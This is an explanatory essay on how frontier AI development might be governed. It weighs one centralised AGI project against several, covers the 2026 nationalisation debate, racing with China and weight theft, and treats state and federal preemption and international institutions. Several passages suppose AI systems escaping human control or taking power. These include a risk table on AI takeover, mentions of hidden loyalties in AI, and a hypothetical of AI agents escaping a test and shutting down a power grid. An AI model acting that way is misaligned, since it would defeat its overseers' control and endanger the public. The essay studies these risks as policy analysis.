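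The US government might not have to buy any companies to create a single frontier AI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the supply of essential goods. A president could perhaps use the act to claim so many advanced chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

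Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a partnership of allies instead. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban all other frontier training in their territory. Countries outside the project that also stopped such training would get cheap access to its models and a share of the profits.

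The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. To stop the United States from taking over, each founder's leaders could shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could unlock a model.

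Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows why its leaders might want more than an American promise. In 1943 Britain and the United States secretly agreed to share nuclear research and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Three years later Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Technical controls would be harder to cancel than that agreement. But half of the AGI project's data centres would be in the United States, where American soldiers could seize them.

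The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It faced competition from national satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The AGI project would ban its closest competitors, so dissatisfied members would have fewer alternatives than Intelsat's did. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) warns that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The draft treaty would therefore be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

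A project led by the United Nations would represent more of the world and be more likely to include China. But Forethought thinks it is less feasible, because it would need more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

### The nationalisation debate of 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. By June, politicians were discussing public ownership. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote on company decisions, appoint board members and pay dividends to citizens.

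President Trump was also interested in public stakes. His administration had already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake that had grown in value from $10 billion to $50 billion, according to Dolan in *Automatic for the people?*. Kalash (2026) notes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Kalash argues that nationalisation usually begins with subsidies, national security vetoes and stakes like these, rather than with a seizure.

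The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that the public should use the Defense Production Act to take over the AI companies without paying their owners. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy executives, who also expect it to eliminate many office jobs. He points out that one senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, yet still works on the technology. Outsiders can't see into the companies well enough to tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to help sell shares.

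Courts would probably block a confiscation of this kind. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Ackerman's reasons also support taking control away from executives more than they support giving it to the government. He worries that AI companies are becoming part of the national security state, but nationalisation would put them fully under its control.

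In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes all forms of nationalisation, including small government stakes in AI companies. He argues that people discover through competition which technologies and businesses work, and that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He fears this would harm free speech and innovation. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

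Thierer's argument about discovery is strong against a single project, but much weaker against a small, non-voting government stake, which would leave companies free to try different things. A large stake would also create a conflict of interest, because the government would be regulating a company it partly owned. If a safety test delayed a model and cost its developer $10 billion, a government with half the shares would lose $5 billion, while one with 5% would lose $0.5 billion.

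Others would nationalise only in particular circumstances. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders suggest that the government consider taking over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decide the companies are not financially viable, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some advocates would settle for "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety.

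Public ownership would not necessarily reduce the number of developers. A government could own half of each of five AI companies and let them compete, or it could give all the chips to one private company in which it owns no stake. The 2026 debate was mostly about who should profit from AI and who should control it, and only partly about how many projects there should be.

### Racing between Western developers

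In a 2024 analysis published by Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined centralising Western AGI development into a single project. They define this as merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the leader. They use "Western" to mean more or less American.

A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it should have less reason to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could race one another, and regulation could also restrain competing developers if there were several projects. Centralising would also end any competition between developers to be safer, including their incentive to scrutinise each other's models.

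They conclude that centralising would reduce racing in the West, but perhaps not by much if the alternative is well-regulated competition. Their argument is weakest on whether competition would be well regulated. By November 2026 Congress had not passed a law to restrain a race, and the White House accord was voluntary. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused risky work without merging.

### Racing with China

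Combining all the West's chips in one project could increase America's lead over China. Faster American development might then make the race less intense, because the United States could slow down before the most dangerous steps without falling behind.

China might respond by centralising its own development. Suppose several American projects would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. These invented figures show what could happen if combining resources cuts the time by a quarter:

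| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American projects | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| One American project, and China doesn't respond | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| Both countries centralise | 18 months | 22.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Both centralise, and bureaucracy delays the American project by 3 months | 21 months | 22.5 months | 1.5 months |

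If both countries speed up by the same proportion, the American lead shrinks and both have less time for safety research. China could also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, the home of TSMC. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay in favour of many centres of power, warns that a rival might even attack first if it believed one project was about to dominate the world.

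A larger lead would reduce the danger only if the United States used it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson point out that this could be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China. They say the overall effect on the race is unclear, but their best guess is that centralising would intensify it.

Recent diplomacy gives some reason to hope for restraint. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi called for coordination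 against AI's safety risks, according to a Chinese state newspaper (Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*).

But neither country has agreed to slow down. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If either government announced a national project to win the race, the other would find it harder to defend this cooperation at home.

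### Protecting models from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes RAND's finding that it may be impossible to keep weights safe from a determined state without government help. A single project would probably get that help and would have fewer systems to defend.

Suppose four developers each independently have a 10% chance a year of having their model weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, compared with 10% for a single project with equally good security. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead over China, a 34% chance of theft reduces the expected lead to about four months.

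However, a single project would be a much more attractive target. The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and secret towns, but Soviet spies still copied the design of its plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was very similar. In the example, a single project would still be safer unless the extra attacks raised its chance of theft above 34%. The comparison also exaggerates the danger of having four developers if only one has a model worth stealing.

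Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but more attackers would try, and they don't know which effect would be larger. They think centralising is more likely to stop theft by criminals and small states than theft by China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive. They also expect that the US government could secure several projects, or require them to secure themselves. That would take consistent enforcement, because a thief needs only one developer with weak security.

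### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson are most worried about concentrated power. A single project would make a coup easier, partly because few outsiders could expose hidden loyalties in its AI. People elsewhere could also lose access to tools that would greatly improve their lives. And the project would be closer to the government, if only because a president could spend more time on one project than on each of five.

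Good design could prevent some of this. The law could bar the project from lobbying or buying media companies, make it publish its risk assessments, and let many companies sell services based on its models. But Hadshar and Davidson consider competition more reliable than rules of this kind. A developer with rivals has to sell good models to survive, whereas a government that required its only project to share its models could later drop the requirement. They have seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

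### A tentative case against centralising

Hadshar and Davidson think centralising is probably a bad idea because it would concentrate power. They expect it to do little to prevent AI from escaping human control or to help the United States reach AGI before China. But they call the effects very unclear and describe their work as a rough research note. They are more certain that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

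They list several findings that could change their minds:

- only a single project could be made secure enough;
- governments prove unable to regulate a race between Western developers;
- China would not speed up much in response to a single American project;
- somebody designs a single project that reliably shares its services and resists a coup.

They also think a project's quality matters more than the number of projects. A single project with real checks on its leaders could be much better than several badly regulated ones, and several well-regulated projects could be much better than an unchecked monopoly. They therefore recommend work that helps whether there is one project or several, such as better security and ways to find hidden loyalties in AI.

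### If AI itself is the greater danger

The conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to take power from humans. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and acknowledge that many others put it higher. Suppose a single project would reduce this risk by a quarter but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 4% to 8%:

| Risk of AI takeover with several projects | Combined risk with several projects | Combined risk with one project |
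|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | 14% |
| 16% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 34% | 30.5% |

Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 8% likely should prefer several projects, while someone who thinks it is 30% likely should prefer one, even if they agree about everything else. Both could be wrong if centralising increased the risk of takeover, which Hadshar and Davidson consider possible because of the race with China.

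Several projects also mean several chances to build an AI that escapes control, as in the unilateralist's curse. If AI took power from everybody, it would no longer matter which humans had held it before. The bureaucracy of a single project might even help. It is a disadvantage in a race with China, but if no rival were close, slower progress would give safety researchers more time.

### If the government runs the project badly

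The care taken in a single project depends on its leaders, whom a president would probably choose. President Trump dismisses the fear of AI, so the leader of an American project founded in late 2026 might well do the same. With several developers, a reckless appointment at one would leave the others free to be careful. But a president who can't regulate a single project well probably can't regulate five companies well either. Hadshar and Davidson similarly say that both arrangements depend on a competent government.

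Government projects can move quickly and try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project built the bomb in about three years, and pursued several ways of producing the material for it because nobody knew which would work. An AGI project could similarly fund competing teams. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to safety. However, the same leaders would decide which teams to keep, so their mistakes could affect every approach.

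### If power will concentrate anyway

Some people favour a single project because they expect one to emerge anyway and would rather design it carefully now. Training costs are rising, AI that improves itself could put one developer far ahead, and governments are likely to take more control as AI becomes a military asset.

Hadshar and Davidson think these pressures will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in $250 billion a year and costs $100 billion a year to develop, two projects that split the revenue equally can both make a profit. To stop the leading project from getting too far ahead, a government could require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best model, after adjusting for improvements in method. The government can also get the AI it wants through defence contracts.

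Events in 2026 support part of this reply. The US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models and punished the company over its contract terms, without merging it with another developer. But these events also weaken Hadshar and Davidson's case for several projects, because separate developers offer less protection if one president can pressure them all.

### One project for the initial training only

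Davidson has suggested a compromise. One closely monitored body would do the pre-training, in which a frontier model learns from vast amounts of text and other data, and would test the result for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then adapt its models by training them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and would compete to sell products built on them.

Western developers would then not be racing to pre-train larger models. The central body couldn't sell services at monopoly prices or use its models for political lobbying, and customers could still choose between suppliers. Davidson thinks more work is needed to find out whether anyone could reliably limit the body's power. The body would still have the strongest models before anyone else, and would need to turn some of them into capable AI researchers to test how dangerous they were.

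Changes in how developers train AI have probably made the plan less effective. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning after pre-training, which OpenAI chose to pause in August 2026. If the companies could do unlimited reinforcement learning, they could still race to dangerous capabilities. The central body would have to control large reinforcement learning runs too, which would leave the companies with less to compete on.

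### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Baruch Plan was the best-known attempt to put a dangerous technology under a single international body. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had.

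Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy all atomic weapons, and it insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

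Each side's proposal would have left the other exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The Soviet Union also expected the Western majority at the UN to outvote it. Historians disagree on whether a more flexible American offer could have succeeded, since Stalin had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb as fast as possible.

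The United States and China would face the same problem if they tried to replace their AI developers with one joint project. The leading country would want inspections before it shared its models, and the other would want a share before it stopped its own training. They could start by working on inspection methods together. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions, which helped bring into force a 1974 treaty limiting those explosions.

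### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The US government created the Manhattan Project and owned what it built. Hardly anyone in the American private sector was trying to make an atomic bomb, so the project shows what a government can start but is weak evidence of what happens when it merges existing competitors. AI companies, by contrast, already own the models, employ the researchers and serve hundreds of millions of customers.

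*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares an American president's power to order a nuclear strike alone with the power of AI companies' chief executives, who can each release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The decisions differ, though, because the harm from a model usually comes later, when other people misuse it, and no government has ever offered nuclear weapons to the public. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a strike, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. A single state AI project would give control of the most advanced AI to a president who can already launch nuclear weapons alone.

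AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material. Power stations use uranium that is less enriched than the uranium in bombs, so inspectors can measure enrichment to tell whether a plant is making material for weapons. At a data centre they could count the chips and measure the electricity, but as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace. Model weights are also easy to copy, while a country that wants more enriched uranium has to produce or acquire it.

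Special chips might help, either by requiring a licence to operate or by limiting how many can work together. RAND thinks that such chips are possible but could take years to develop and install. Supporters of a more flexible design estimate that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concerted work. Until such chips exist, a country could join an international project and secretly continue training its own model.

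### Safety features for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about how to make a US government project safer if one were ever set up. She takes no position on whether it should be. She proposes seven features:

- Early warnings: staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Employees can also object anonymously, through a representative.
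- Emergency pauses: any technical employee can halt a training run, but longer pauses need approval from more senior people. The president can also order a halt.
- A board with legal power: technical experts must approve each major step, such as training a larger model or using a new one inside the project.
- Separate auditors and risk forecasters: one team checks whether the safety measures work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe before each step.
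- Research on verification: scientists develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
- An intelligence and planning office: it tracks other countries' progress and prepares for crises such as stolen weights or an attempted coup within the project.
- Limits on automated research: the board decides how much AI may speed up the project's own work, so that people can still supervise it.

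The intelligence office would be separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. An AGI project that made a similar mistake could skip tests to stay ahead of a rival that was far behind.

The board would need a supermajority to approve steps that are hard to reverse, and the engineers would have to give it evidence that going ahead was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet produce such evidence for AI much more capable than today's. She expects a project that followed her rules would have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that had founded the project to beat China would then have a strong reason to change the rules or replace the board.

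These features mostly protect against accidents and theft. Hastings-Woodhouse does not study the wider danger of concentrated power, and she wants the board to rule only on technical safety, not on how the government uses AI. A project could therefore pass every safety check and still build AI that helped a president stay in power illegally.

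## Arrangements between the extremes

A country can centralise some tasks more than others. It could put one agency in charge of guarding dangerous models and let each school district write its own rules on homework. Most serious proposals mix the extremes this way and differ mainly in which tasks they centralise.

### Weakest links and best shots

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted shared benefits by how people's contributions combine. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the weakest contributor determines how safe everyone is. If several missile batteries defend a city against a single missile, one hit is enough, so the best contributor determines the result. In the ordinary case, such as households cutting their smoke, the total of all contributions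 determines the result.

The difference affects where extra effort does the most good. Suppose three countries put 9, 8 and 2 units of effort into a task. The result is 2 if it depends on the weakest link, 9 if it depends on the best shot, and 19 if efforts add up. Three more units from the weakest country would raise the weakest-link result to 5 but leave the best-shot result at 9. If the strongest country added them instead, the best-shot result would rise to 12 and the weakest-link result would stay at 2.

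Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link tasks less than other shared tasks, since a resident who builds a low wall floods his own land too. But nobody gains by building his wall higher than the lowest one he expects others to build. In a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues, groups of 14 to 16 people played a weakest-link game for money. Everyone would have earned the most if all had chosen the highest effort, yet by the tenth round most chose the lowest. When people played in pairs and kept the same partner, most pairs reached the highest effort. Five developers might therefore protect their models better than fifty would, if each would suffer from a leak. A developer that bears little of the harm has less reason to protect its models.

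Six tasks in AI governance sort roughly as follows:

| Task | What determines the result | What that suggests | Why someone might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a dangerous model's weights from leaking | The least careful developer | A common minimum, enforced everywhere | Good defences in hospitals and power stations limit the harm from a leak |
| Finding a safety technique | The best team | Many teams, with shared results | The technique only helps where developers adopt it |
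| Monitoring incidents | The sum of the reports | Many observers using one format | One missing report could be the important one |
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | The best test, if its results are shared | One or two excellent laboratories | Different tests find different faults, so efforts add up |
| Keeping advanced chips from smugglers | The laxest exporter | Common licensing rules | A few stolen chips can't train a frontier model, so the total matters |
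| Setting rules for AI in classrooms and clinics | Each place's own rule | Local decisions | Developers usually sell the same model everywhere |

Some tasks need only one team to succeed at first, but later need every developer to take part. If each of five research teams independently has a 30% chance of finding a way to detect deception in a model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. For the method to work across the industry, even the least careful developer then has to use it. A government could pay many teams to search and then require every developer to adopt what they find.

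The tasks that most need common rules need a minimum standard rather than an identical rule for everyone. A developer that guards its model weights better than the law requires doesn't endanger anybody by doing so.

### The American fight over state laws

A floor is a common minimum that allows stricter rules, while a ceiling forbids them. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. As a ceiling, it would override New York's 72-hour deadline. As a floor, it would leave New York's deadline in place and override only longer state deadlines, such as 30 days.

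The first attempts in Congress would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal safety standard. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast reports. Because the moratorium set no federal standard, a senator could vote to remove it and still prefer a national standard to fifty sets of state rules. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

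The president then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, created the task force and the funding penalty that later put pressure on Colorado. An executive order can direct federal officials and attach conditions to some grants, but it can't repeal a state's statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. According to Broadband Breakfast, the privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

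In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

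Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On audits, however, the proposed ceiling was higher than any state's existing rule. Illinois is the only state that will require frontier audits, and only once a year.

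Haworth's complaint is stronger for dangers nobody has foreseen. If a new kind of accident happened in the first year, no state could respond with a new rule for developers until the freeze ended. Keith reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said of such a freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter warning that companies would use the freeze in court against other state laws.

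### From ceiling to floor

The sponsors then split up their draft, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July. Section 9(b) would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits or incident reports. States would have kept their general laws, protections for children and rules for businesses that use AI.

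The bill also centralises a task that depends on the weakest link. It would let one federal secretary, and no other federal official, restrict a frontier model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, a court could review the order, and Congress would receive a copy. These checks matter because a single official could use this power against a company he or she disliked.

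On 19 November Trahan published an outline that makes Section 9(b) a minimum standard. The federal law would override state laws that protect the public less than it does, but not those that protect the public more. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI helps to build its own successors. They add that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

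Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass an AI package before the end of the year, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). In early December the FRONTIER Act was still in committee. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so Trahan would then have to reintroduce hers. Democrats will control both houses, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes.

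The governors' proposal, also from 22 November, divides authority by subject, leaving the risks of developing AI to the federal government and its uses to the states. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, reports that the governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models, regular reviews of the rules, and no rules that favour large companies over small ones. The governors admit that government doesn't understand AI well enough to regulate it, and Townhall mocks them for this. That lack of understanding is a better reason to let states try stricter rules, and to review them often, than to set one limit for the whole country.

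Each of these designs guards against some failures and leaves room for others:

| Design | What it prevents | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| A freeze on state rules with no federal ones | Conflicting state rules | A race among developers with no legal minimum |
| A federal ceiling | Conflicting rules, and states undercutting one another | One mistake, or one successful lobbying campaign, that sets the limit for everyone |
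| A federal floor | States undercutting one another below the minimum | Conflicting rules above the minimum |
| Division by subject | Duplicate rules | Gaps, and disputes over where a rule belongs |

Disputes over whether a rule regulates use or development would be common. A state that forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm is regulating use, but a developer may have to retrain its model to comply.

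### Who decides that a rule is stricter

A 72-hour limit is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but most laws differ in several ways at once, which makes them much harder to rank.

Fiefia's own bill, Utah's HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Suppose Utah passes it in 2027, and a federal law requires reports within 10 days but gives whistleblowers no right to sue. Utah's law would then be weaker than the federal law on deadlines but stronger on whistleblower protection.

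A judge who compared the two laws as a whole would have to keep or cancel all of Utah's, while one who compared them clause by clause would cancel the deadline and keep the right to sue. Comparing clause by clause protects the public better, but developers would have to obey the strictest clause from every state, which is close to the patchwork that companies complain about.

The choice of judge matters as much as the method. Courts are fairly independent but slow, and courts in different regions may disagree. A federal agency could decide faster, but companies could then get a strict rule removed anywhere by persuading that agency alone.

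When an agency decides whether a state may exceed a federal minimum, the state's freedom to do so can depend on who is president, as California's did with car exhaust rules. California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency to enforce its stricter limits. The agency refused a waiver for greenhouse gases in 2008 and granted it in 2009, after a change of president. It withdrew a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022, after another change of president.

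Trahan had not released the full text of her new version by the end of November, so the public could not know who would decide. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave remaining conflicts to the ordinary legal test, under which a state rule gives way if it directly conflicts with a federal one. That would at least give the decision to judges.

### Ostrom's conditions

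In polycentric governance, many centres make decisions under shared rules, which pure distribution lacks. In one form, many rule-makers set their own rules above a shared set of minimum standards.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage pastures, fisheries and water together. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes Törbel, a Swiss village with a grazing rule from 1517: nobody may send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. Villagers could easily check this, and the official who fined offenders kept half of the fine. From many such cases, Ostrom drew eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet:

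| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on what is shared and who may use it | Fairly clear for training, which needs many chips, but not for published weights |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Possible for everyday uses, but not for harm that crosses borders |
| People who live under the rules can help change them | Weak, because people outside a developer's country have no vote there |
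| Monitors who answer to the users | Weak, because developers choose and pay most outside evaluators |
| Penalties that start small and rise | Present in some state laws, absent from the White House accord |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Courts within countries, though rarely quick or cheap, and little between the US and China |
| Higher authorities respect the group's right to make rules | In dispute, as the attempts to override state laws show |
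| Small groups nested within larger ones | Present in the EU and the US, but with no binding global layer |

The conditions hold best for everyday uses of AI within one country. Dangerous models fit them least, partly because Ostrom's villages could recover from their mistakes. If Törbel's farmers overgrazed the pasture, they could see the damage and send fewer cows the next year. A small fine for a first offence makes sense when the damage can be repaired, but not when that offence is publishing the weights of a model that can attack power stations.

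Ostrom recognised that some problems are too large for one village to manage. In a 2010 paper on climate change, she argued that cities and regions shouldn't wait for a global treaty before cutting emissions, but accepted that strict rules in one place can push polluting work to another and that some people will benefit without contributing. AI training could also move to places with looser rules, so local rules for dangerous models need support from agreements between countries.

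### Wide membership or strict rules

Strict treaties put some countries off, so negotiators often have to choose between many members and demanding rules. Cihon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between breadth and depth. One of their examples is the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which let each country choose its own target and imposed few legal duties. This was partly to let the United States, which has since left the agreement twice, join without a Senate vote.

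Suppose ten countries each produce a tenth of the risk from AI. If a strict treaty cuts its members' risk by 60% but only four countries join, total risk falls by 24%. If a mild treaty cuts its members' risk by 20% and all ten join, total risk falls by 20%. The strict treaty is slightly better if the risks add up. It is worse for a weakest-link task, where everyone's safety depends on the least careful country, because dangerous training can move to the six countries outside the treaty.

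The trade-off is easier if only a few countries need to join. Nearly all leading developers are American or Chinese, so a strict agreement between the two countries would cover most frontier development. Other countries would have little say in it, although a disaster could harm them just as badly.

Where several institutions deal with the same problem, a government can also take its proposal to whichever suits it best. This is called forum shopping, and Cihon and colleagues think it could help or hurt AI governance. Forum shopping helped campaigners against landmines. When talks under a UN weapons convention produced only weak limits, Canada and others started separate negotiations, and 122 countries signed a ban in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China did not.

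Forum shopping usually favours the powerful, who lose less by abandoning a forum they dislike. Rich countries moved talks on patents and copyright from UN bodies into trade negotiations, over the objections of poorer countries. In AI, a government can now choose among the UN, the new organisation in Shanghai and bilateral talks. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), while his officials were pursuing direct talks with China.

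### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China announced their AI dialogue in September in almost identical words, but under different names. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both say the countries will use it to exchange views on risks and benefits, and will set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents.

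On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agreement he described after the Shenzhen meeting, on human involvement in military decisions, goes further than a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's remarks doesn't mention how compliance would be checked or whether the dialogue held the session promised for November. Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

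An incident channel could be useful even between governments that don't trust each other much. Suppose AI agents escape from an American test and shut down part of China's electricity grid. Without a warning from Washington, Beijing might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. Both governments would want to avoid that, however fiercely they compete.

The US government can only warn China about incidents it knows of, though. California gives developers up to 15 days to report some critical incidents to a state office. The warning channel will work much better if federal officials hear from developers within hours.

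Bessent still describes an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. So far the dialogue includes the two countries that matter most but requires very little of them.

### A design with four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, asks for much more. He borrows from the nuclear regime, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits who may have the bomb. His design links four institutions:

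| Institution | What it would do | Where control would lie |
|---|---|---|
| National regulators | Assess large training runs in advance, set security standards, inspect data centres and decide on risky releases | Spread among countries |
| International AI Agency | Check that each country's rules are good enough and that it enforces them | One body |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Let only countries that the agency has certified import the most advanced chips | Shared among members |
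| Allied public-private partnership | Carry out frontier training for the United States and its allies, starting with a pilot | One project |

Countries would comply because refusing inspections would cut them off from the chips that frontier training needs. Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make these chips. Each item on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips rely on only one to three companies. Inspectors could also check for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip busy with such a run might not answer in time.

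Belfield says his case would be much weaker if AI stopped depending on ever more computing power, or if developers learned to train models on scattered chips. The threat of cutting off chips also fails against a country that makes its own. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own, though he thinks China is probably many years behind. The threat is strongest while China is behind, but it also gives China a powerful reason to catch up.

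Exporters would also have to keep to the agreement. The US Commerce Department has already approved chip sales to Chinese companies with ties to military suppliers, under rules it wrote itself.

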